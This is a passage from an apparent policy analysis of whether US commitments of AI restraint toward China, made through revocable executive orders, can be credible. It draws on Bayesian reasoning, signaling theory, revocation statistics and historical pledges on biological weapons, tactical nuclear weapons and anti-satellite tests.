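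Policy may also tighten in response to perceived danger, whoever is president. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model partly inspired the draft that Trump shelved in May, and calls the June order a fundamental shift from his earlier hands-off approach. But Trump also cut the review period from 90 days to 30 while the alarm over Mythos was still fresh. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order provides the basis for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory. Officials have since finalized the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and participation is still voluntary.

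If the danger explanation is right, Washington should make testing compulsory or delay a release after a serious incident. If an AI system caused great damage and the scheme stayed voluntary, an observer should largely abandon this explanation. It also fits poorly with Trump's decision to revoke the 2023 order in January 2025, although nobody had shown that frontier models had become safer.

These explanations can all be true at once, since a government can want to lead, time its decisions to suit lobbyists, and start testing models when it is frightened. The record up to late 2026 fits a mixture fairly well. The US has consistently wanted to lead, domestic politics explains much of the timing, and fear has led to more testing but no compulsory limits.

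### How far should the evidence move a belief?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real American intentions.

Suppose that in January 2025 an observer sees a 40% chance that the new administration would hold back if China did, and a 60% chance that it seeks dominance regardless. Suppose also that an administration willing to hold back would revoke Biden's order with probability 0.5, and one seeking dominance with probability 0.9. Out of 1,000 imaginary administrations, 400 would be willing to hold back, and 200 of those would revoke the order. The other 600 would seek dominance, and 540 of those would revoke it. So 740 would revoke the order, of which 200 would be willing to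 hold back:

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.74 ≈ 27%.

In July 2025 the Action Plan comes out under the title "Winning the Race". Suppose an administration willing to hold back would use such language with probability 0.6, and one seeking dominance with probability 0.95. The observer updates again, starting from 27%:

(0.27 × 0.6) / (0.27 × 0.6 + 0.73 × 0.95) ≈ 19%.

The observer's estimate has fallen by half, but the second step contains a mistake. It treats the plan as fresh evidence, although Trump had ordered it in January, three days after the revocation, as a way to achieve dominance. Anyone who had read the January orders could have predicted the tone of the plan, whatever the administration's deeper intentions. If officials working under those instructions would have used race language with probability 0.95 in either case, the plan adds nothing:

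(0.27 × 0.95) / (0.27 × 0.95 + 0.73 × 0.95) = 27%.

The truth may lie in between. If an administration willing to hold back would have been slightly less likely to use race language, say with a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.95, the estimate falls to 25%. Analysts can easily make the same mistake with fact sheets, speeches and interviews if they treat each one as separate proof of hostility, when all of them may reflect a single decision.

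The 0.5 is also probably too low. The Republican platform had promised repeal, so even a Republican president eager for a deal with China would have had a strong reason to revoke the order. If the probability is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the revocation lowers the estimate only from 40% to 37%.

A more basic problem is that nobody has tested the belief, which is about what Washington would do if China held back. Trump did resist curbs when Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Xi was calling for human control of the technology, which is not an offer to slow Chinese developers. Beijing would learn more from the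 American reply to a specific offer, even a small one, than from rereading the Action Plan.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in a 1970 book. He used "signal" more narrowly than most scholars now do, for statements and gestures that a deceiver can easily produce. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, explains an index as evidence that is too difficult to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A job applicant's claim to speak Mandarin is a signal, while an hour of fluent conversation is an index.

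"Winning the Race" is a signal. The data centers now going up across the United States are an index, because they cost billions of dollars and satellites can photograph them. They are good evidence of how much computing power American companies want, but poor evidence of whether Washington would accept limits, because a government that hoped to negotiate limits might let companies build just as fast until it had a deal.

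Unplanned choices between caution and speed are more useful. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing after the White House had already invited executives, so he is unlikely to have staged the episode for Beijing. It suggests that a few technology executives can reach the president overnight, but that a safety review can survive their objections.

What counts as an index depends on the observer's theory of how the other country works. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example that someone who believes leaders start conflicts abroad to distract people from trouble at home will treat social unrest as an index of coming aggression, while a colleague who rejects the theory will not. Similarly, a Chinese analyst who thinks technology investors run American policy will study who calls the president, while one who thinks the security agencies run it will pay more attention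 to the National Security Agency's role in testing models.

Indices can also lose their value. If American officials learned that Beijing judged their sincerity by the number of government safety testers, they could hire more and ignore the testers' findings.

### Messages for other audiences

On 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi came to the White House, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) notes that this was the third time in three days he had pushed back against calls for safety rules. He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a conspiracy, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

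Trump was attacking Americans here, including Anthropic's chief executive and people who oppose data centers, but a reader in Beijing could easily have taken the attack as a refusal to discuss limits with China. Yet less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also covered the agreement.

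A foreign reader goes wrong by judging an American president's promise of victory as though it were addressed to Beijing. Politicians say what their audience rewards. If American voters and investors like to hear that the country will win, a president who is open to a deal with China will promise victory almost as often as one who is not. By Bayes' rule, the promise should then hardly change the observer's estimate of whether the president is open to a deal.

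One official may address several audiences in a single interview. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models and praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips. The military agreement might reassure China, while the talk of a firm line suited Americans worried about chips reaching China.

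Bessent said the two subjects had nothing to do with each other. That is reasonable, since two rivals can both want to avoid an accidental war. But the understanding has so far required little of either side. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent's wording ruled out launching a "major military operation" without human involvement, which leaves open what counts as major and how much a human must do.

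Observers also tend to be selective about which acts they attribute to domestic politics. Yarhi-Milo expects leaders who already distrust a rival to dismiss its reassuring acts as deception or a product of domestic interests, while taking its hostile acts at face value. A hawk in Beijing might explain away the June order as an attempt to calm American voters, but treat "Winning the Race" as a sincere statement of strategy. A careful observer would make the same allowance for domestic politics when reading both documents.

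A careful observer should still give some weight to what a president tells voters, because those statements can limit the president's choices even when they reveal little about what the president wants. A president who has promised victory may find it embarrassing to slow down later, even for a good deal.

### Why reassurance is harder to read than a threat

Scholars broadly agree that governments can show that they are willing to fight, but disagree about whether governments can show goodwill. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) gives three reasons why goodwill is harder to show.

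One is that power shifts. A weak state that is growing stronger has good reason to behave well for now, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behavior reveals little. Its threats become more believable as its strength grows. Yoder's main modern example is China trying to reassure the United States in the early 2000s. With AI the roles may be reversed. If officials in Beijing expect a technical lead to free Washington from its present constraints, they can infer little from American moderation in 2026 about how Washington will behave in 2030.

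Another reason is that reassurance is often risky even for an honest government. Slowing AI development to show goodwill makes a country more vulnerable to both its rival and third parties, whereas buying weapons to show resolve at least leaves it with the weapons. A well-meaning United States might therefore refuse to slow down, so its refusal is only modest evidence of hostile aims. Yoder also finds that governments have a reason to reassure only if the other side could otherwise do something that harms them. If Washington believed that China would race at full speed whatever the United States did, it might offer no reassurance even if its aims were entirely benign.

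The third is that observers often cannot tell which issue motivated an act. The H200 sales could reflect goodwill towards China, a wish to keep Chinese developers dependent, or Nvidia's influence. In a dispute over known differences, governments gain by being clear about their priorities. Yoder recalls that the United States acknowledged in the 1960s that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. A government trying to look harmless has the opposite incentive, and will blame its hostile acts on whichever issue matters least to the other side.

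This distinction also suggests that some of the talk about winning the race may be bargaining, though nobody in Beijing can know how much. Governments that are bargaining tend to exaggerate how far their aims conflict to win concessions. Washington and Beijing are bargaining over tariffs, and their truce may depend on a meeting planned for mid-December 2026.

Reassurance is still possible in theory. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that it can work if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. These results may not carry over to real governments, because laboratory players have no intelligence services, nationalist newspapers or decades of suspicion.

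Research on people with strong prior views is less encouraging. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of people who needed reassurance least, which polarized opinion further. If Chinese officials react similarly, an American gesture would mainly persuade those who already favored cooperation.

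Leaders and intelligence services may look at different evidence. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany. Leaders relied heavily on their own expectations and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence services concentrated on the weapons they had learned to count. None of these cases involves China, but the pattern may well apply there. If it does, Xi's impressions of Trump could outweigh the text of any executive order, while Chinese military analysts would count data centers and drones.

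Jervis identified a bias that would affect both groups. Snyder summarizes it as a tendency to overestimate how much rivals intend the harm they cause, and to underestimate how much they are reacting to one's own behavior. Chinese readers may therefore dismiss Bessent's remark about dangerous Chinese models as a pretext, even though fear of Chinese AI may be one of the real causes of American policy.

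Yoder suggests that limited hedging can help if a government does it whatever the other side says. A deceiver then gains less from false reassurance, because it will face some opposition anyway. China's drive to replace American chips might have this effect, although Americans who see it as preparation for a contest are unlikely to find it reassuring.

### What carries over to 2029?

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. What Beijing has learned since 2025 will help it predict what the next administration does only if the US government's underlying disposition, which scholars of signaling call its "type", outlasts the president.

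If the type belongs to the president, the observer in the worked example has learned only about Trump and must start again at 40% with his successor. The cancelled signing gives this view some support, since Trump's dislike of the text was enough to stop a policy his officials had prepared.

If it belongs to the party, the 27% estimate also applies to a Republican successor, while the estimate for a Democrat starts at 40%. With even odds on the election, the forecast for 2029 is about 34%. The 40% may be too high, because Biden's chip controls and his memorandum are also evidence about Democrats.

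If the type belongs to the American state, the forecast is 27% whoever wins, and Biden's conduct should lower it further. The strongest support for this view is that both administrations restricted chip sales to China and tried to speed up data center construction at home.

The answer probably varies by policy. The US seems to want to stay ahead in AI whoever is in office, so Beijing should expect that to continue in 2029. Compulsory reporting by developers seems to depend more on which party holds the White House, and could well return under a Democrat. Willingness to strike a particular bargain with China seems to depend most on the president, so it is the hardest to forecast. A major AI accident before 2029 could change all of these forecasts if policy does respond to danger.

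The approaching end of a president's term could also weaken a sincere offer. In *A Question of Costliness*, Haynes models how short time horizons can, under some conditions, lead to hedging and so undermine a benign state's ability to show its intentions. If Trump offered China a bargain in 2028, Chinese officials could believe that he meant it and still prepare for a successor who would not honor it.

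## Can an order that any president can revoke carry a credible commitment?

An executive order can support a promise of restraint for a few months, and perhaps until the White House next changes party, but rarely longer, because the president who signs it cannot bind the next one. An order is more useful to China if it causes a delay that a successor cannot make up, or if China needs assurance for only one step at a time, but Executive Order 14110 met neither condition.

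### The skeptical argument

The case against relying on such an order has three premises:

1. Restraint is worth something to a rival only if it lasts.
2. A new president can cancel an executive order at little cost.
3. The rival knows this.

A skeptic would conclude that Beijing should not rely on American restraint that rests on an executive order, and so should not hold back in return. Beijing certainly knows that presidents can easily cancel orders, because the Federal Register publishes the revocations. But the claims about duration and cost are only partly true.

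### Restraint that does not last

If an order barred American companies from starting any training run above 10^26 operations, and a new president cancelled it after six months, the companies could start training again at once but could not get the six months back. China would have gained some time even though the promise was easy to break, but probably less than six months, because the companies could keep buying chips and running smaller experiments during the pause.

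A short commitment can also be enough if the two countries move in small steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each month of a joint pause is worth 2 units to China. If the United States resumes training first, China loses 5 units in the month it takes to notice and follow. With a chance q that this happens in a given month, pausing for that month is worthwhile if

2(1 − q) > 5q, which means q < 2/7, or about 29%.

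In an ordinary month, the chance that a president cancels a recent order of his own is probably far below that. It may be much higher in the January after an election, so China could resume training the month before. Americans could foresee this and resume even earlier. If both sides knew when the order would end, this reasoning might repeat until neither side paused at all. Uncertainty about the election makes that less likely, because neither side knows which month will be the last.

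The step-by-step approach fails if a single month of cheating does lasting damage. If China would lose 500 units instead of 5, the chance of cheating it can tolerate falls to 2/502, or about 0.4%. Anyone who expects AI progress to accelerate sharply therefore has less reason to rely on small steps.

Revoking an order at least gives public warning, unlike breaking a promise in secret. But the warning helps only if China can react in time. Six months' notice helps little if China needs two years to catch up. A president can also quietly stop enforcing an order without revoking it, or cancel a classified directive without announcing it.

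China may not need the promise to last forever, either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a rival who expects to catch up needs American restraint only until the strategic situation changes. If Chinese officials thought their developers would catch up by 2030, an order that lasted until then would be enough.

### How often do presidents revoke orders?

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders alone. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how Congress and public opinion limit presidents, covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them (33%) and substantially amended 330 (11%). In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) looked at orders from 1937 to January 2021 and found that about three quarters were never revoked.

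New presidents have good reason to issue executive orders early because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, an order lets them act on campaign promises without waiting for Congress or for an agency to write rules. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Trump cancelled far more on 20 January 2025, when he revoked 78 documents, though that count includes memoranda and so is not strictly comparable.

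*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 and found that an executive order is more likely to be revoked when the current president's views are far from those of the president who signed it. Orders signed when the president's party controlled Congress were also more likely to be revoked. Thrower argues that presidents who face a hostile Congress write more moderate orders, which give their successors less to object to.

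Congress also affects whether a later president revokes an order. The political scientist William Howell theorizes that presidents act alone mainly where Congress is too divided to respond with a law. Even then, Congress can call officials to hearings. Consistent with this theory, *Between Two Fires* finds that the odds of a revocation were 86% lower when the president's opponents controlled Congress. The odds were also 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of the president than when 28% did.

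This protection tends to be missing when an order is most at risk of being revoked, just after the White House changes parties. At each of the last six changes, from Clinton in 1993 to Trump in 2025, the new president's party also controlled both houses of Congress, though twice only through the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. New presidents are also usually more popular than they will be later.

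Biden signed the 2023 order while Republicans held the House, which should have helped it survive. But it was a long order on a prominent subject, and such orders are more vulnerable to revocation.

Some orders survive even under presidents who strongly oppose the ones who issued them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Amid the Norm Smashing, Some Durability Remains* notes that Clinton's 1993 order on White House review of regulations was still intact near the end of Trump's first 100 days in 2025. That order gives any president more control over federal agencies, so presidents of both parties have a reason to keep it. A successor would have less reason to keep an order that holds the country back in a race.

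A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk can add up. The figures are illustrative. Suppose the White House changes party at half of all presidential elections, and a president from the other party revokes the order 90% of the time. The order then survives one election with probability

1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55,

and two, if the same odds apply again, with probability

0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30.

The 90% figure suits an order that the other party has promised to cancel. Most orders are much less likely to be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky put the average chance of revocation in the next full presidential term at 11%, and found that a change of party adds about 4.5 percentage points. At 11% per term, an order would have about a 79% chance of surviving two terms. Chinese officials should therefore pay at least as much attention to how much the parties disagree about an order as to its legal form.

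An order's credibility also depends on when in the term the president signs it. Biden signed his less than 15 months before his term ended, so an election soon put it at risk. A president who wanted to give China the longest possible assurance would sign in the first few weeks of a term.

### What outlasts a revocation?

A new president can cancel a policy but may not be able to undo its results. In 2015 Obama ordered police forces to return certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but Lowande and Poznansky found that the revocation had no practical effect on the equipment police received. The Defense Department had scrapped much of what came back, and in Michigan the National Guard had blown up old armored vehicles for target practice.

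One study classed about 41% of orders as having results that are hard to reverse, such as selling land, moving equipment or releasing secrets. Presidents had revoked 21% of these orders, compared with 30% of the rest. Most of Biden's AI order was easier to reverse, because a duty to report ends when the order does. The information companies had already handed over was an exception, but it was of no use to China.

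Habits and interest groups can also help a policy last. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* compares two policies that presidents set without Congress. The first is a ban on American funding for foreign organizations that provide or promote abortion. Since Reagan introduced it, Democratic presidents have repeatedly lifted it and Republican presidents have restored it. The second came from Obama's officials, who told federal prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that state law allowed. Trump's attorney general withdrew that guidance in January 2018, but two years later there was still no clear sign that prosecutions had resumed, and by then the industry had grown strong enough to defend itself.

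In Foster's model, groups too weak to get a law passed may receive an executive order as a consolation. They often fail to defend it because they are still weak. An order survives if it strengthens its supporters before an opponent takes office.

Biden's reporting rules did not last long enough for any industry to depend on the reports, and companies answered only one survey. Voluntary testing has lasted longer. Developers that had agreed to it under Biden agreed to something similar under Trump in May 2026. Large developers may now prefer testing they know to rules they cannot predict, but continuing to test models does not amount to restraint.

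### Four ways to make a promise costly

A president cannot promise on a successor's behalf but may be able to make a promise harder to break. James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly. A government ties its hands when it does something that is harmless now but will hurt it if it later backs down, such as making a public pledge. It sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover, whatever it does later.

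Quek adds two more types, installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs are incurred in the future whatever the government does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the government can recover at least some of them by keeping its word. Quek distinguishes all four types by when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on its later conduct. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies them to AI.

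CSET counts public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands. An executive order can tie the hands of the president who signs it, since revoking one's own order is embarrassing, but it doesn't constrain an opponent who later takes office. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, so keeping it would have broken a promise to his voters. An order would be harder for the other party to revoke if that party's leaders had also publicly endorsed it.

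CSET's examples of sunk costs include licensing schemes and test facilities. A president who spent heavily on them would show that he took the dangers of AI seriously. But his successor might not share that concern, and could use the same facilities to prepare models for military work.

For installment costs, CSET suggests long-term verification of AI systems and tools that track how data centers use their chips. Quek warns that these signals are less convincing if the government can stop them. Suppose a president orders 12 years of inspections at the start of a term. With the illustrative odds above, a rival should expect the inspections to last 4 + (4 × 0.55) + (4 × 0.30) years, or about 7.4. The rival should also expect them to stop just when a less friendly president takes over.

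CSET's examples of reducible costs include investment in more interpretable AI models. Such investment is a poor signal of restraint towards China, because it benefits the United States whether or not the country holds back. A better signal would be a large deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise, but a president would probably need Congress to provide the money.

Signing an order can also lose a president political support. *Between Two Fires* reviews some research finding that the public is wary of presidents acting alone, and that presidents issue fewer directives when they are unpopular. But in *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?* (Grossmann 2024), Kenneth Lowande argues that presidents often issue orders to claim credit, and that this wins them news coverage and interest group support. Beijing would learn something from an order that lost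 the president votes or donors, but only about that president.

### Testing the four mechanisms

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one type of cost, set at random at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A rating of 0 meant very unlikely and 6 very likely. The average ratings were:

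| Cost of the signal | Sunk | Tied hands | Installment | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.42 | 4.45 | 4.00 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 4.18 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 4.27 | 4.91 | 4.35 | 4.95 |

Threats with a high sunk cost or a high reducible cost were clearly more credible than a threat with no cost (p < 0.001 for each). The effect of tied hands was smaller (p = 0.035), and the difference for installment costs could easily be chance (p = 0.147). At the low cost level, only reducible costs made the threat more credible.

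That apparent advantage of reducible costs may owe a lot to wording. In both the tied-hands and the reducible version, X ends up losing nothing if it acts and 2 or 10 if it does not, and the ratings at those levels were very similar. They differed mainly when both signals cost nothing.

The results are only a rough guide to promises of restraint. The participants judged threats of war instead, and they were ordinary Americans reading about imaginary countries. More importantly for executive orders, the scenario didn't raise the possibility that Country X would soon have a new leader.

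### What would make American restraint believable?

Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the United States develops AI so powerful that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way against any rival and keep that position indefinitely. A rival that feared this might start a preventive war. They ask how the United States could convince such a rival that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival, even if it could.

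They think such an advantage may not be possible. They also use "restraint" more narrowly than most people would, excluding any decision to slow down or to avoid gaining the advantage.

In their model, sunk costs do not credibly signal peaceful intent. Suppose that a preventive war would do 10 units of harm to the United States, and that an aggressive American government would gain 50 from dominating its rivals. A peaceful government would sacrifice up to 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 60, because avoiding the war also lets it gain the 50 later, so it can match any sacrifice the peaceful government is willing to make. This differs from the used-car warranty, where the crook had more to lose by imitating the honest seller.

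This result does not apply to a real slowdown, because a slowdown shrinks the American lead and so reduces what an aggressive government could gain. In the model, the money is lost without affecting the lead.

Tied hands can work in the model only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the value of domination, which is 50 in this example. Patell and Guest doubt that embarrassment would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish a dominant United States.

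They also consider what happens if a peaceful government may turn aggressive, for example because a new president takes office. Let p be the probability of this, c the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and V the rival's loss if the United States tramples it. The rival stays peaceful only if

p × V ≤ c, or p ≤ c/V.

If being trampled is 20 times as bad as the war, p can be at most 5%. The 45% chance of revocation in the illustrative calculation is far above that. But a president who revokes an AI order may not want to destroy another country's independence. If one in ten such presidents did, p would be 4.5%, just under the limit. If China also saw only a one-in-four chance that the United States would ever gain a decisive advantage, the overall risk would be about 1%. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is much easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain, as they probably are.

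However, deciding not to start a war takes much less trust than deciding to slow AI development. War with the United States would do China so much damage that even modest reassurance might help to prevent it. Continuing to develop AI does China comparatively little harm, so the same reassurance might do nothing to slow the race.

For the near future, Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures. These include regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They also suggest stronger congressional oversight of secret weapons programs and of the use of force, and a policy against first strikes, which a president could set by national security memorandum. They think several of these measures together might be enough, though no single one would be.

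Combining measures helps less if one person can cancel them all. Suppose five measures each have a 55% chance of surviving the next election. If each survived or failed independently, the chance that at least one survived would be about 98%. If all five depended on who won, it would be 55%. Trump cancelled 78 documents with one order, so 55% is the closer estimate for measures a president can take alone. The proposals that require Congress to act are less exposed to this problem.

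Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative ways to prevent the United States from exploiting its advantage, or to penalize it heavily for doing so. Engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to an attack. A first strike by the United States could automatically cut the power to its own military data centers. Both ideas need sensors that neither side can fool, and a rival would have to be sure that no secret weapons or data centers existed outside the system.

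Patell and Guest's most practical idea of this kind is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A new president could revoke the order that sent the chips abroad, but revoking it would not bring them back. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and they are not sure it should.

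## What happened to earlier presidential pledges of restraint?

Since the 1960s, presidents have promised on their own authority to limit weapons, sanctions and emissions, and some of those promises are still in force. The ones that survived mostly gave up things the armed forces could do without, and neither party fought them. Those that one party opposed from the start ended soon after that party won the White House. The 2023 AI order also gave up little, but it was partisan, like the pledges that ended.

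### Germ weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and would limit its research to defenses such as vaccines. He said he did so because germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*).

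The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, put the policy into effect. Under its first item, officials were to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare", because Nixon was treating the two differently. He kept chemical weapons and promised only that the United States would never use them first. Any later president could have cancelled the memorandum by issuing another.

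The armed forces gave up little when Nixon renounced biological weapons, since nuclear weapons could already deter a germ attack. But Nixon backed the pledge with physical steps. By 1973 the Army had destroyed its stocks, and part of its main biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had become a cancer research center. Nixon also endorsed a British draft treaty that until then only Canada had supported. It became the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1974 and which came into force in 1975.

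The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its own program. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992. The US State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and still maintains an offensive program.

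The treaty has no inspections. Since 1987 its members have exchanged annual reports, but in 2024 just over 110 of the 186 members submitted one. Russia has consistently declared "nothing new" in its reports on its biodefense research.

Nixon's pledge to give up germ weapons also failed to convince the Soviet scientists it might have influenced. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, recalled in a memoir that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were hiding their work. Nixon's promise was sincere, and the United States destroyed weapons to keep it. But a germ weapons program can fit inside ordinary-looking laboratories, so Soviet officials could not easily confirm that the Americans had stopped.

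China joined the treaty in 1984, but the State Department believes China had an offensive program from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean it broke the treaty for several years. China denies ever having had one. The State Department says it lacks the information to tell whether China has eliminated the program.

Even so, the United States has kept Nixon's pledge for 57 years, through eight changes of party in the White House and despite learning that its main rival had cheated.

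### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

George H. W. Bush made a much larger pledge on 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow had raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025), Bush promised to withdraw all land-based tactical nuclear weapons (those with a range under 300 miles) from overseas bases and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, submarines and naval aircraft.

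Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. By contrast, the two countries had taken nine years to negotiate the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* estimates that the 1991 pledges took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, the deepest nuclear cuts so far. The pledges were politically but not legally binding, and included no way to check that either side kept them.

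Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. American commanders had kept nuclear artillery in Germany to stop a Soviet invasion, which was unlikely by 1991. He also urgently wanted Soviet warheads in safe storage before the Soviet Union broke up. Fuhrmann and Early's *Following START* finds that the pledges can't be fully explained without considering Bush as an individual. It argues that the best explanation for his choice is prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when they expect to lose something. This supports the view that willingness to bargain depends heavily on who is president.

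Russia's compliance is disputed. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N*, argues that Russia never removed its ship-based weapons as promised, citing the nuclear-capable cruise missiles now on its surface ships. These missiles may not be carrying nuclear warheads, though, and inspectors cannot check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, the State Department found no sign yet in 2026 of a large-scale increase in Russia's short-range warheads.

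The pledge has outlasted the good relations that produced it. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that in February 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired, a senior State Department official called Russia's larger number of tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

The US Navy had taken its nuclear cruise missiles off its ships and submarines by mid-1992 but kept the option of returning them to attack submarines. The Obama administration judged the missile redundant in 2010, and the Navy finished retiring it in 2013. The Trump administration proposed a new one in 2018, and the Biden administration tried to cancel it.

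Congress overruled Biden. In the defense law for 2024, it ordered the Pentagon to have the new missile working by September 2034, and by May 2026 it wanted the Navy to field the missile by 2032, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026). According to the same report, the Trump administration had left the missile out of its 2027 budget request. A statute now requires the United States to build the kind of weapon that a president gave up in a speech, which shows that Congress can bind a president to abandon restraint as well as to maintain it.

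### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" and wanted other countries to promise the same. The White House published the pledge as a policy announcement, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022).

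The pledge gave up very little. The Secure World Foundation (2022), a research group that had long called for such a step, observed that it made explicit what had been implicit US policy since 2008, when the Navy shot down a failing US satellite. The pledge covers only tests, so the United States may still develop anti-satellite missiles and use them in a war.

Anti-satellite missiles are also rather poor weapons. The victim would know at once who had fired, and the debris would endanger everyone's satellites, including the attacker's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* adds that most nuclear early-warning satellites fly too high for nearly all existing interceptors to reach. Jamming and cyberattacks leave no debris, and the pledge does not cover them. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace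 chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) still lists the United States, Russia and China as the three countries with the most significant arsenals for attacking satellites.

This promise is the easiest of the five to check, because a destructive test leaves fragments that other countries can track for years. China destroyed a satellite in January 2007, and more than 2,500 of the pieces were still in orbit 18 years later.

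By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, but China and Russia had not. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly called on all countries to make it. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* puts the vote at 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against. Both have long wanted a treaty against placing weapons in space, and a Chinese diplomat could fairly object that the United States stopped testing only after showing that its interceptor worked.

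China had already gone 15 years without another destructive test, regardless of what the United States promised, so the vote does not show that it wanted to keep testing. For the same reason, Washington can claim little credit if China continues to refrain from such tests.

The Pentagon strongly supported the pledge, and 22 American companies signed a statement backing it. Trump does not appear to have withdrawn it, though his officials talk about space in a very different tone. In February 2026 a retired Space Force colonel told The Washington Times (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's remarks on space dominance were among the most aggressive he had heard in public. Four and a half years is also a short time to judge a pledge that nobody has had much reason to break.

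### The Iran deal, 2015

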